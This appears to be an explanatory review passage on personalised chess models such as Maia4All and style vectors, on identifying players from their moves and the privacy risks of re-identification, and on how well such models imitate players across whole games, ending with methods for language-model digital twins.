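The improvement is real but small. In a game with 40 decisions, the model of Anna would match about 21.3 of them instead of 20.6. The change in perplexity means the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the move actually played rises from 22.1% to 23.3%. The differences between neighbouring rows of the table are smaller still. With about 225,000 test positions, chance alone could shift an accuracy by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, so the difference between 20 and 50 games is weak evidence on its own.

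Twenty games already give three quarters of the improvement that 2,500 games do. This could mean that most of a player's style shows up quickly, or it could mean that 128 numbers can't hold much more. Another experiment points to the second explanation. Tang and colleagues compared the usual method with a version in which the shared weights could change along with the player's vector:

| Games per player | Shared weights frozen | Shared weights free to change |
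|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53.22% (perplexity 4.299) | 52.97% (perplexity 4.375) |
| 500 | 53.65% (perplexity 4.230) | 53.95% (perplexity 4.195) |

Freezing the weights helps when the record is short, presumably because it prevents overfitting, but with 500 games it lowers accuracy. Changing the whole network on 500 games gave higher accuracy than changing only the vector on 2,500, so the longer records must contain information about the player that the vector alone doesn't capture. Tang and colleagues still prefer to freeze the weights, because the difference is small and storing a separate network for each player takes a lot of space.

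### How much of the gain comes from matching

The matching step does very little on its own. It is useful mainly because it provides a starting vector that training can improve quickly. When Tang and colleagues used the average of the matched prototypes without further training, accuracy for players with twenty games was 51.67%, which is 0.2 points better than the original Maia-2. Perplexity was slightly worse, at 4.546.

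Starting from rating alone did worse at this stage, with an accuracy of 50.08%. That is more than a percentage point below the original Maia-2, even though the starting vector was Maia-2's own vector for the player's rating band. This is probably because Maia-2's 11 rating vectors were not part of the retraining, which changed the shared weights to suit 1,100 new vectors, so the weights no longer fitted the old ones.

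If so, the comparison between the two starting points overstates the benefit of the prototypes. A fairer rating-based starting point would average the retrained vectors of all the prototypes in Anna's rating band, regardless of which ones she resembles. Tang and colleagues don't report that test. They plotted the matched starting vectors and found that these lay roughly along a line from weaker to stronger players, with some scatter, so much of what the matching network detects may be playing strength.

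Carlson ran something close to the missing test, on a system built around Maia-3. Each newcomer started from the average vector of the players in their 250-point rating band. This average reflects only the newcomer's rating, yet before any fitting it improved predictions by 0.81%, measured by average negative log-probability. Fitting it to ten of the newcomer's own moves raised the improvement only to 0.83%. Without this starting point, a vector fitted to 100 moves improved predictions by 0.29%, and one fitted to 500 moves by 0.94%.

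The average for a rating band was about as useful as several hundred of the player's own decisions. This supports the claim that a good starting point can make up for scarce data. It also suggests that a simple average provides much of the benefit, and that the early gains come more from how people at Anna's level play than from how Anna herself plays.

Other work from 2026 doesn't settle what matching adds. Hanna cites Maia4All but starts each grandmaster's vector from the base model's representation of the player's rating, as Sogliuzzo and colleagues did. None of these three papers uses a matching network.

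Some of the 0.60 points from retraining may also come from something other than individual style. Carlson describes the released version of Maia-2 as trained on rapid games, while the prototypes and test players were all playing blitz, which is faster. If Tang and colleagues started with that version, retraining would have taught it how people in general play blitz. Retraining another model on the same games, without identifying the players, would show how large this effect is.

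### Is it 250 times more efficient?

Tang and colleagues describe their method, Maia4All, as 250 times more data-efficient than earlier ones, a figure they get by dividing 5,000 games by twenty. The gains are similar in size. In the 2022 tests by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, models of players with at least 5,000 games gained 1.8 points over the nearest version of the original Maia. With twenty games, Maia4All gains 1.9 points over the same baseline.

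But the two methods were never tested on the same players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues fine-tuned the original Maia on games from 2013 to 2020, while Tang and colleagues started with Maia-2 and used games from 2023. The nearest Maia matched 53.2% of moves for McIlroy-Young and colleagues' players with 5,000 games and 51.3% for Tang and colleagues' test players, so the two groups weren't equally predictable to begin with. Tang and colleagues didn't test the older method because published results showed it needed more data than their test players had.

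The figure of 5,000 games is also uncertain. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that personal networks did harm at 1,000 games and helped at 5,000, but they tested no group in between, so the method could start to help well below 5,000.

Other results make it doubtful that fine-tuning a whole network requires thousands of games. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a version with free weights on twenty games per player, and it still beat Maia-2 by 1.5 points, although it had the advantage of starting from the retrained model. Omi and colleagues tested both kinds of method on the same players and also found little difference between them. Some of the factor of 250 is therefore probably due to how the older networks were trained.

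The comparison also counts only the newcomer's games and leaves out the prototypes' games, which provide up to 110 million positions, each labelled with the player who faced it. This is the right way to count if Anna has played only twenty games, because the prototypes' games are already public and a creator needs to process them only once. It would be misleading in a field where nobody has a long record yet, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that depending on prototypes could limit their method there.

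Another limitation is that the test players had long records. The same 110 players appear in the tests with 2,500 games, so each must have played at least that many in 2023, or about seven a day. Tang and colleagues simulated short records by hiding most of each player's games. Someone who has just joined Lichess may play more erratically and won't have a settled rating, which would make them harder to model. The prototypes were also very active players, so they probably resembled the test players more than they would resemble a typical beginner.

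In one respect, the test was probably harder than real use. Tang and colleagues used the earliest games in each record to predict the latest. At seven games a day, twenty games cover about three days, and months could pass before the games being predicted. In that time, the player might improve or take up new openings. Anyone modelling Anna in practice would use her most recent games, which should be a better guide.

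The claim also covers only the first couple of points of improvement. With 2,500 games, Maia4All gains 2.5 points over the original Maia, and its progress slows well before that. The personal networks of 2022 gained 5.2 points for the players with the longest records. Twenty games may now give Anna a gain that once took 5,000, but they don't give her a model as good as the ones her most active rivals could have had in 2022.

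### How much improvement is possible

Tang and colleagues defend the size of their gains by arguing that people's inconsistency keeps the best possible accuracy far below 100%. If Anna would castle six times out of ten in a position and push a pawn the other four, no model can match more than 60% of her moves there. A gain of two points is therefore a larger share of the achievable improvement than it seems.

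The argument is sound, but nobody knows how far below 100% the limit is. The direct way to find it would be to check how often players repeat their own moves when a position recurs, but positions seldom recur outside the opening. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that, ten moves into a game, fewer than 10% of positions had also appeared in the same player's training games, even though each player had thousands of them. Most studies leave out the opening moves, where repetition is common.

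Tang and colleagues also say that their gain of 2.5 points with 2,500 games is around half the difference between Stockfish and the original Maia at predicting amateurs' moves. That fraction looks too high. In the 2020 tests by McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, the best-suited versions of Maia beat Stockfish by about ten points or more, so 2.5 points would be roughly a quarter of the difference at most.

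Maia-2 was not close to the limit of accuracy, whatever that limit is. In *Chessformer*, Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1% of moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same positions. Maia-3 gained those 5.1 points using no information about the player except a rating, and the gain is nearly three times what Maia4All gets from twenty games. Many moves that Maia-2 missed, and that might have been mistaken for personal quirks or inconsistency, were predictable from the position and the player's level.

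Part of Maia-3's advantage comes from using the earlier moves of the same game. Maia-2 and Maia4All use only the current position, a choice Tang and colleagues defended by calling the effect of earlier moves "anecdotally small". *Chessformer*, which shares two authors with the Maia4All paper, reports that accuracy rose substantially when the model also used the seven previous positions. A player's last few moves can reveal a plan, and perhaps something about the player.

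A personal vector may add less to a better population model. Maia4All's vectors, fitted to 800 decisions, lowered the average negative log-probability by 3.5% compared with the original Maia-2. Carlson's vectors, fitted to 500 decisions and added to Maia-3, lowered it by 0.94%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Carlson's vectors are a quarter as long and the players were different. Still, some of what Maia4All learned from Anna's twenty games probably wasn't specific to her.

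## Why can a model that misses almost half of a player's moves still identify the player?

The personal networks of 2022 matched only four to five percentage points more of their players' moves than the best general model did. Yet given 100 unlabelled games by one of 400 players, McIlroy-Young and colleagues could use the networks to name the player 98% of the time. They ran all 400 networks on the games and picked the player whose network matched the most moves. Identifying a person from their actions alone is called behavioural stylometry, and nobody had trained the networks to do it.

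A model that misses almost half of a player's moves can still identify the player because identification combines the evidence from thousands of moves. The player's own model only has to be wrong slightly less often than each of the other 399 models.

### Counting hits

Suppose Anna's model matches 55% of her moves and every other player's model matches 50%. A single move then says almost nothing about who played it. But 100 games contain about 4,000 of her decisions, so her model should score about 2,200 hits and each wrong model about 2,000. If every hit or miss is independent of the others, the standard deviation of the difference between two models' totals is

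$$\sqrt{4000\,(0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.50 \times 0.50)} \approx 45$$

The gap of 200 hits is about 4.5 standard deviations. Any one wrong model has about a four-in-a-million chance of scoring more hits than Anna's, so a mistake is very unlikely even with 399 wrong models.

With twenty games, or 800 moves, the gap shrinks to 40 hits and the standard deviation to 20. The gap is now two standard deviations, so each wrong model has a 2.3% chance of scoring higher than Anna's. That would be a small risk with only one wrong model, but with 399, about nine would score higher on average. Her model would still come first a little under half the time, because the average is raised by some unlucky samples in which dozens of models score higher than hers.

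McIlroy-Young and colleagues also prove how many moves are enough to guarantee success. Let $n$ be the number of candidates, $p$ the accuracy of the wrong models (at least 0.5), and $p(1+\varepsilon)$ the accuracy of the right one. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 is a relative gain of 10%, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. If $\delta$ is the highest acceptable chance of failure, the right model comes first with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever the number of moves $m$ satisfies

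$$m > \frac{24}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right]$$

The proof sets a threshold halfway between the two expected totals, at $pm(1+\varepsilon/2)$ hits. It uses Chernoff bounds, which limit the probability that a sum of independent hits and misses is far from its average. A wrong model reaches the threshold with probability below $e^{-\varepsilon^2 m/24}$, and when $\varepsilon$ is small, the same bound applies to the probability that the right model falls short of it. Adding these probabilities for all $n$ models gives at most $n e^{-\varepsilon^2 m/24}$, and requiring this to be less than $\delta$ gives the formula.

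For 400 players, a gain of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives 2,400 × (5.99 + 2.30), or about 19,900 moves. The paper prints $\ln(100)$ in this calculation, but a 10% chance of failure requires $\ln(10)$. Using $\ln(100)$ would give about 25,400 moves, which contradicts the paper's statement that fewer than 20,000 are enough.

Even 19,900 moves is about 500 games, five times what the experiment used. The bound is cautious. At 4,000 moves, it puts each wrong model's chance of reaching the halfway line at up to 19%, but the actual chance under the same assumptions is less than 0.1%. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of moves needed grows. Halving the model's advantage quadruples that number, whereas raising the number of candidates from 400 to 40,000 increases it only from 19,900 to about 31,000. The 31,000 figure is optimistic because it assumes that every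 new candidate is as different from Anna as the old ones were, and a larger group will contain more people who play like her.

### How often the personal networks name the right player

The share of the 400 players that the networks identified depended on the number of games and on which moves counted:

| Games | All moves | Without each side's first 5 moves | Without each side's first 15 moves |
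|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Random guessing would identify the player 0.25% of the time. The counting example correctly predicts that accuracy rises with more games, but its percentages are off. Ten games contain about 350 decisions after the first five moves of each are excluded. With that many, the example predicts success less than 20% of the time, but the networks identified the player 47% of the time. With 100 games, the example predicts over 99%, and the networks' accuracy was 95%.

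The most likely reason is that some players are much more distinctive than others. Players with unusual habits stand out within a few games, but a small number are still hard to tell apart after a hundred. The advantage is also often larger than the example assumes, because a personal network predicts other people's moves less accurately than the general model does.

For comparison, McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify players from how much each of their moves worsened the position. It was right at most 1.4% of the time, so the networks were not relying on playing strength alone.

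McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tried identifying players from their blunders alone, defined as moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10%. Blunders made up about 35% of all moves, and using only these raised the success rate slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%. The researchers suggest that mistakes are the most revealing moves, but the increase amounts to two or three players out of 400, which is weak evidence for that. Still, accuracy did not fall when about two thirds of the moves were removed, so people clearly do make characteristic mistakes.

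### How much depends on openings

Success falls so sharply across the table because most players repeat a few openings. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested how well openings alone identify a player. Their simplest method, which uses no neural network, tallies the first five moves a player makes in each of 100 games, then picks the candidate whose tally from another 100 games is most similar. It identified 99.0% of the same 400 players, slightly more than the personal networks did using every move, and 93% of players in a pool of 2,844.

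The paper's main method is an embedding, which turns a player's games into a vector, or list, of 512 numbers. A network processes the board before and after each move, combines the moves into a vector for each game, and averages those into a vector for the player. Training used 63.7 million games by 16,181 players. It moved each game's vector closer to its player's average and further from other players' averages, a technique borrowed from software that recognises people by their voices. To identify someone, the researchers compute a vector from the unlabelled games and find the candidate whose vector is closest.

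This method still worked well without the openings. It identified 95.3% of the 400 players using only moves from about the fifteenth onwards, while the personal networks identified 55.2%. It did not rely on differences in strength either, since it was right at least 92% of the time when all the candidates were rated within 100 points of each other.

The opening still has an effect when the first moves are ignored, because the arrangement of pawns at move fifteen depends on how the game began. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues plotted vectors computed only from later moves, players with the same favourite first move clustered together. A version of the network trained only on later moves identified 39% of 232 players, compared with 99% for the main version. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also split individual players' games as White by whether they had opened with the king's pawn or the queen's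 pawn. The two groups were, on average, as far apart as the games of two different people.

Much of what these methods recognise is therefore the player's memorised repertoire. Among top players, the simple tally is even more accurate than the embedding, which was trained on amateurs. With openings included, the tally identified 65% of the players tested from a pool of 2,157 highly ranked players, and the embedding identified 55%. The embedding's accuracy fell to 31% when openings were excluded.

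### Larger crowds and shorter records

These results show how the embedding performs as the pool of candidates grows. They use 100 games per player, without the openings. The last column shows the five-move tally applied to the moves just after the cut-off.

| Candidates | Embedding | Five-move tally |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 95.3% | 47.8% |
| 2,844 | 85.4% | 26.8% |
| 9,465 | 73.7% | 17.1% |
| 41,184 | 54.0% | 8.5% |

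Naming the right person out of 41,184 more than half the time is still remarkable, but a test on 400 people would have overstated the accuracy at that scale. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) provides a formula with two adjustable parameters that uses small tests to forecast how accuracy falls as the group grows. For a method that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000, the formula predicts only about 21% among 10,000. Across 476 measured curves, its typical error was about five percentage points when forecasting for a group ten times larger.

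Omi and colleagues report a much smaller decline, from 99.8% accuracy among 400 players to 94.4% among 47,864. They fitted a new style vector to 100 of a player's games and matched it to the closest stored vector. They appear to have included the openings, which probably explains much of the difference from the embedding's 54%. They also tested a model whose shared adapters were trained on only 400 players. It correctly identified 87.6% of 10,000 players outside its training data, choosing each time from the same 10,000.

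The same method correctly identified 86.7% of the 1,000 Rocket League players tested, out of 2,000 candidates, even though the game has no memorised openings like those in chess. Style vectors had made predictions of these players' actions only three percentage points more accurate. But the model makes ten predictions a second, so 100 five-minute matches provide about 300,000 predictions. Many are nearly redundant, but together they still provide a lot of evidence about who is playing.

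Maia4All needs fewer games because its matching network is trained to tell players apart. Tang and colleagues report that the network picked the right person out of the 1,100 prototypes 89% of the time. It used 800 positions, or about twenty games, leaving out the first five moves of each game. The network had trained on other games by the same people, so this result measures how well it recognises familiar players. For newcomers, the same amount of data improved move prediction by less than two points. A similar network for prose picked the right author out of 100 for 94.7% of passages, each about 2,000 tokens long. Some of that success may come from subject matter and characters' names rather than style.

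Grandmasters are harder to tell apart because they all know a wide range of strategies and often agree on the best move. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small chess model on each of ten grandmasters. This raised accuracy on the grandmaster's own moves by 0 to 4.7 points. When they compared the probabilities the models gave to the moves actually played, the right grandmaster ranked first in nine cases out of ten. As with perplexity, probabilities can reveal a difference that counting correct predictions doesn't show. Frisoni and colleagues also tried other stylometry methods, including one based on the embedding, but these couldn't consistently tell the ten apart.

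### Identifying a player is easier than imitating one

A high identification rate doesn't prove that a model has captured how a person decides. The five-move tally identifies 99% of players but doesn't predict their sixth move, and the embedding can't choose a move at all.

The same problem affects models that can play, because identification depends only on how they compare with one another. If Anna's model matched 35% of her moves and the others matched 30%, the gap over 4,000 moves would still be 200 matches, or about 4.8 standard deviations. The researchers could identify her just as reliably with a model that missed about two-thirds of her moves. A model could also identify her by one or two strong habits, such as pushing the edge pawn early, while being no better than average at predicting her other moves.

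The personal networks can identify players, so fine-tuning must have taught each one something specific to its own player. If it had only made the networks better at predicting chess players in general, each would have gained accuracy equally on everyone's games, and picking the highest score would have been no better than guessing. But the embedding identified 95% of the players from their later moves, while the personal networks identified 55%, so Anna's later moves contain a good deal of information about her that a model trained to imitate her doesn't use.

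### Tracing anonymous behaviour

Since identification needs so little accuracy, removing a person's name from a record of their behaviour may not make it anonymous. Many serious chess players have a second account, sometimes to try out new openings without their rivals knowing. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that their embedding could link such an account to the player's main one, so they restricted access to the trained model. Playing different openings on each account would make the link harder to find, but it takes effort and wouldn't suit someone who wants to play normally in private.

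A style vector carries the same risk. If a company deleted Anna's name and games but kept her vector and the shared model, anyone with access to both could fit a new vector to her public games and look for a stored vector that matches it.

These chess methods work only if the investigator already has labelled games by the right person. Most of the tests also guarantee that the person is among the candidates, which an investigator usually can't know. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest rejecting a match when even the best model predicts the games poorly, but they give no figures for how well this works.

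Location records can be traced to a person even without other location records known to be theirs. A 2013 study, cited in *Singling out people without knowing their names* (2025), found that four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of hourly phone locations. Matching a unique trail to a name used to take an investigator's time. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) automated that step with AI agents. Given the movements of 43 volunteers, the system named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. People with a larger online presence were easier to find, especially those listed in a public register of residents. The study did not measure how many a human analyst would have found.

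Other everyday records are less revealing. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026) tested whether people could be recognised from which phone apps they used, when and in what order. The first guess was right for 15% to 22% of people, depending on the group, and the right person was among the top five guesses for 30% to 42%. The rates were lowest in the largest group, which fits Rocher and colleagues' observation that app use and writing style have not worked well for identifying people in large populations, whereas location has.

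Weak evidence of different kinds can add up, just as it does over many chess moves. *Quantifying the Persistence of Daily Routines* (2026) found in three studies that people divide their time among a few routines in stable and distinctive proportions. It warns that combining different types of records makes a person's pattern even more distinctive. If an app log narrowed the candidates to five people, an investigator who also knew roughly where the phone had been could identify the right one.

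## Does the likeness hold in new situations and against new opponents?

Researchers measure both move-matching accuracy and perplexity on positions that the real player reached. After each prediction, they discard the model's move and go on to the next real position, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. A model that plays a whole game has to continue from its own moves. If the model of Anna matches 55% of her moves and each match is independent, it has about a 0.25% chance of matching ten in a row. It will soon be in a game that she never played, where a high score on her real positions doesn't guarantee that it will still play like her.

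### Why the best guesser is not the best copy

Suppose the real Anna castles in six out of ten similar positions and pushes the edge pawn in the other four. A model that always castles will match 60% of her moves. A model that makes each choice as often as she does will match only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), although its behaviour over many games is the same as hers. Researchers usually score a model's most probable move instead of a move it plays. Both models then get 60%, so the score doesn't show that one of them never pushes the pawn.

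*UniMaia* (2026), which presents a chess model that people steer with written instructions, also reports "expected accuracy", the probability the model gave to the human's move. This measure has the same bias, since the model that always castles would average 60% and the faithful one 52%. Perplexity ranks them correctly. It is 1.96 for the faithful model and infinite for the other, which gave no probability to a move that Anna often plays.

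The bias matters most for mistakes. *Otter* (2026) reports that its model, which takes the clock and earlier moves into account, systematically underpredicts blunders. In most positions, any particular blunder is less likely than some sensible move, so a model that always plays the move it rates most likely will rarely blunder. Over a whole game, it would probably play better than the person it imitates.

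Picking moves at random according to the model's probabilities restores the variety, but getting the frequency of each move right isn't enough to reproduce a player's style. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, define style as a probability distribution over whole games, including the order of events. They point out that two players can have the same average accuracy even though one plays worse when the position becomes complicated and the other plays better. A model could match Anna's overall rate of blunders and still be unlike her if it made them in quiet positions instead of the sharp ones where she makes hers.

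### Comparing whole distributions

Sogliuzzo and colleagues designed their measure to allow for this natural variation. They modeled sixteen leading players, each with one learned vector added to a frozen Maia-2. In the version with search, the model explores possible continuations 100 times before choosing a move and ignores moves that Maia-2 gives a probability below 1%.

They describe each move by the board before it and the board after it, which takes 2,304 numbers. A neural network compresses these to 128, and a second method reduces them to two, so that every move becomes a point on a flat map. They divide the map into a grid of 15 by 15 cells and count the share of moves that fall into each cell. This gives one distribution for the player, $P$, and another for the model, $Q$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of them with their average, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

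$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. In the castling example, the faithful model has a divergence of 0 from Anna, and the model that always castles has a divergence of about 0.24.

These are the averages for the sixteen players:

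| Compared with the player's training games | Divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same player's other games | 0.046 | – |
| Maia-2 | 0.159 | 45.0% |
| Maia-2 with the player's vector | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| Maia-2 with the vector and search | 0.101 | 26.3% |

The measure distinguishes between players. Two sets of games by the same player diverged by at most 0.069, while games by different players diverged by at least 0.101. By this standard, the best models are still poor likenesses. On average, they diverged from the players they imitate by 0.101, as much as the two most similar players diverged from each other. Even the closest model, that of Bent Larsen, diverged from him by 0.077, more than any player diverged from himself.

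The models also had an advantage that another player would not have. Sogliuzzo and colleagues gave them positions from the target's own games and asked for one move in each. The models never had to reach those positions themselves, so the "before" board in every pair was already right.

It is unclear how much of the improvement from search reflects a closer match to each player's style. Sogliuzzo and colleagues concede that smoothing may explain part of it. They also compare each model only with its own target, so search may have brought every model closer to strong players in general. Checking whether the model of Larsen resembles Larsen more than it resembles the other fifteen players would help settle this. The vectors alone had uneven effects. Viswanathan Anand's reduced the divergence from 0.148 to 0.094, while Bobby Fischer's slightly increased it.

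### Eight grandmasters and the games their models never saw

Hanna's *Amadeus* has the models play complete games against each other and tests whether it matters which player each model imitates. The models imitate eight elite grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen, Fabiano Caruana, Hikaru Nakamura and Wesley So. All 28 pairs of these grandmasters have played each other often enough to provide a record for comparison.

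Hanna withheld every game the eight target players played against each other. The model of Carlsen, for example, learned from his games against other opponents but not from those against Nakamura or the other six. The published Maia-3 weights might already reflect some of the withheld games, so Hanna trained a new base model of the same design. Hanna trained it first on ordinary Lichess games, excluding those from the targets' known accounts, and then on elite tournament games without any of the eight. The generic model that serves as the baseline is therefore already a model of top-level chess.

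Hanna personalised it with each of the two kinds of style vector described earlier. One replaces the 128 numbers for the mover's rating. The other re-ranks the base model's five most probable moves, adjusting each score according to how closely the move's vector of 32 numbers points in the same direction as the player's:

$$\text{new score} = \text{base score} + \sigma\sqrt{32}\,\cos(\text{move},\ \text{player})$$

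Both the vectors and $\sigma$, which controls the size of the adjustments, are learned during training. Re-ranking can only choose from the top five moves, but these included the grandmasters' real moves about 95% of the time.

When the models play, they choose at random among five candidate moves, weighted by each move's probability after a correction for strength. Stockfish evaluates the candidates, and the correction divides a move's odds by about 7.4 for every pawn's worth of advantage it gives away. This discourages errors that grandmasters rarely make. When tuning the correction on other games, Hanna found that it also made the models less distinct from one another.

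For every pair, Hanna generated 10,000 games with both players personalised, 10,000 with neither, 10,000 with only the first and 10,000 with only the second. That makes 1.12 million games for each method, to compare with 1,609 real ones. The measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between two distributions:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Suppose that in real games between two players, the first wins 30%, the second wins 20%, and 50% are drawn. If games between their models produce 40% wins for the first, 25% for the second and 35% draws, the distance is 0.15, meaning that 15 in every 100 games would need a different result for the two distributions to match. Hanna applied the measure to results and to families of openings, such as the Sicilian Defence.

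| Method | Measure | Both generic | Both personalised | Rank of the correct identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the vector | Results | 0.164 | 0.150 | 143 |
| Replacing the vector | Openings | 0.554 | 0.537 | 1,789 |
| Re-ranking moves | Results | 0.163 | 0.163 | 8,096 |
| Re-ranking moves | Openings | 0.555 | 0.437 | 1 |

Replacing the vector brought the results closer to reality but changed the openings only a little. Re-ranking improved the openings much more, with a better match for 27 of the 28 pairs, but did not improve the results. This may be because the replaced vector serves as the base model's strength input, whereas the re-ranking vectors encode preferences among moves that are already plausible. After seeing these outcomes, Hanna combined the two methods without further training and kept most of both gains (0.152 for results and 0.444 for openings).

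The last column of the table comes from reassigning the eight learned identities among the eight players, so that Carlsen's model might play as Caruana and Caruana's as So. With re-ranking, the correct assignment matched the real openings better than any other of the 40,320 possible assignments. The average over all of them was 0.580, worse than using generic models. So the models had learned something about each player that carried over to opponents missing from their training data.

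The improvement in results depends less on the individual player. The average over all assignments was 0.156, so more than half of the drop from 0.164 to 0.150 appears even when the identities are mixed up, and must reflect something the eight players have in common. The correct assignment still ranked 143rd out of 40,320, which is good evidence that the rest of the drop depends on who is playing.

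### How much of the gain is real

Each pair had played only 25 to 131 of the withheld games. In a sample that small, the mix of openings will differ by chance from the pair's long-run habits, so even a perfect model would appear to be some distance away. To estimate this effect, Hanna drew equally small samples from the simulated games and measured their distance from the full set. For openings, that distance was 0.381 with generic models and 0.319 with re-ranked ones, probably because the re-ranked models use a narrower range of openings. The difference of 0.06 is about half of the total improvement of 0.12, but this is only a rough split because the distances don't simply add up. The test of identities is less affected by this problem because all of its assignments use the same eight personalised models.

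For results, chance accounts for a distance of about 0.105 with generic models and 0.107 with replaced vectors. Subtracting these leaves 0.059 and 0.043, so personalisation removes roughly a quarter of the gap not due to chance. Hanna gives no margin of error for the averages over all pairs.

The gains on single moves are tiny. In games against outsiders that Hanna had kept out of training, the player's own vector lowered the average negative log-probability by 0.0068 with the first method and 0.0093 with the second, so the typical probability of the real move rose by less than 1%. The second figure covers only a short list of candidate moves, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, for all eight players, the player's own vector predicted their moves better than the other seven vectors did. Hanna also used these games to decide when to stop training, so the figures may be slightly too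 favorable.

A preference this weak can still change the distribution of openings because every game begins from the same position. If a model chooses a particular first move slightly more often, an average over all positions barely changes, but a share of all games goes into a different opening.

Openings are also the easiest part of a player's behaviour to copy, since players memorise them. A tally of what each grandmaster plays against outsiders might predict the withheld openings about as well as the models do, but Hanna doesn't report that comparison. Another weakness is that the models never resign or agree to a draw, although grandmasters often do, so they play on in positions where the real players would have stopped.

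The models also receive no information about their opponent except a rating and the moves on the board. A real grandmaster may prepare an opening for one particular rival, and a model trained on games against other opponents can't learn this. Hanna acknowledges that the experiment can't separate such behaviour from ordinary errors in the individual models. Better models of individuals would close the gap if those errors caused it, but wouldn't close it fully if some of a player's behaviour depended on the particular opponent.

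### Habits that change

Omi and colleagues point out that most work on chess assumes a player behaves the same way at all times and in all situations. They suggest fitting separate vectors for the opening, the middlegame and the endgame, or for different defences. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that some players' games look like the work of two people when the first moves differ. Separate vectors would suit these players, but each would be fitted to less data.

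Changes over time are a harder problem because the new data don't exist when the creator builds the model. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston, 2023) studied more than 120 million games by almost a million players and found that a player's range of openings tends to shrink over time, with beginners trying many openings and experts specialising. A model built from Anna's first months of chess would therefore probably play a wider range of openings than she does a few years later.

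Players also take up openings they have never used. De Marzo and Servedio (2023), in *Quantifying the complexity and similarity of chess openings*, built a network linking openings that are similar to play and used it to forecast which ones players would adopt next. The forecasts beat random guessing, so some changes in habit are predictable. None of the models of individual players described here is designed to predict such changes. They reproduce the habits found in a player's past games.

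This assumption seems to do little harm over periods of up to a year. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested their models of individual players on games from December 2020, ten to twelve months after the median training game. The models were 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate on these games than on test games from the same period as the training data. However, the researchers had selected players with stable ratings, and the training data ran up to the end of November. The December moves may also have been easier for any model to predict.

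Carlson also trained on the first 85% of each player's decisions and tested on the last 15%, which came from later games. For players rated above 2500, the personal vectors still improved predictions by 0.41% on average. In the first five moves by each side, about 35% of the test decisions repeated a move the same player had made in the same position during the training period. After the tenth move, fewer than 1% did. Much of the stability a model can rely on is therefore probably in the opening.

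Carlson examined six grandmasters individually. The vectors improved predictions for four and slightly worsened predictions for the other two. Carlsen's vector helped most, raising the system's advantage over Maia-3 from 6.2% to 9.6%, but the test included only 373 of his decisions.

These experiments don't show how quickly a model goes out of date. To find out, researchers would have to freeze a personal model and measure its advantage over a population model after one year and again after five. Hanna's games can't be used to measure this either, because they are split by opponent rather than by date. Sogliuzzo and colleagues fit a single vector to each player's collected games, so for a long career the vector may average the different ways the person played over the years.

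An operator can keep a model current by refitting it to recent games, which takes seconds with a style vector. Deciding how far back to go is harder. If Anna used to push the edge pawn half the time and now does so 30% of the time, a model trained equally on both periods will push it 40% of the time, which matches neither period. Using only the latest games avoids this but leaves fewer decisions to learn from.

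Turk and Polson propose a test that could help. It measures the distance between a player's older and recent games, then repeatedly shuffles the games between the two groups and measures the distance again each time. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the player's style has probably changed. They developed the method mainly to detect cheating and tried it on simulated players, so its value for tracking changes in real players is unknown. It measures only the difficulty of positions and the quality of moves as a game unfolds. If Anna switched to a new opening and played it as well as the old one, the test might not detect the change.

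## How is a language model made to answer as one person?

A chess model learns about Anna only from her moves, but a language model can also use her interviews, survey answers and messages, because they are already text. Developers can therefore build a digital twin, a language model that answers questions as one real person, without training anything. They can also train vectors and adapters, as in chess. The methods range from changing only the model's input to changing its weights.

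### From the prompt to the weights

The simplest method is to put the person's past answers or an interview transcript into the prompt, the text a model reads before it responds. The prompt ends with a new question and an instruction to answer as that person. This can work with any amount of data that the model can read at once. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (2026), each prompt contains a resident's life history, their answers to other policy questions and the new question. The model then scores every possible answer in a single pass.

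A developer can also replace the transcript in the prompt with a profile that a language model condenses from it. This needs the same data, but the model has less text to process for each answer.

Retrieval suits records that are too long for a prompt. The system cuts the record into passages, turns each into a vector, and gives the model only the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues did this with the Google search histories of 316 adults in *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026). The text of the web pages each person had visited averaged 3.2 million tokens, and the system retrieved five 400-token passages for each question. A small language model then predicted which of four answers the person had picked in a general-knowledge quiz.

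The model matched 31% of the participants' answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the participants got 64% of the questions right, so a program that always gave the correct answer would have matched 64%. The result is weak evidence that retrieval captured what each person knew. The model was also overconfident, typically assigning a probability of only about 0.2% to the answer a person had chosen.

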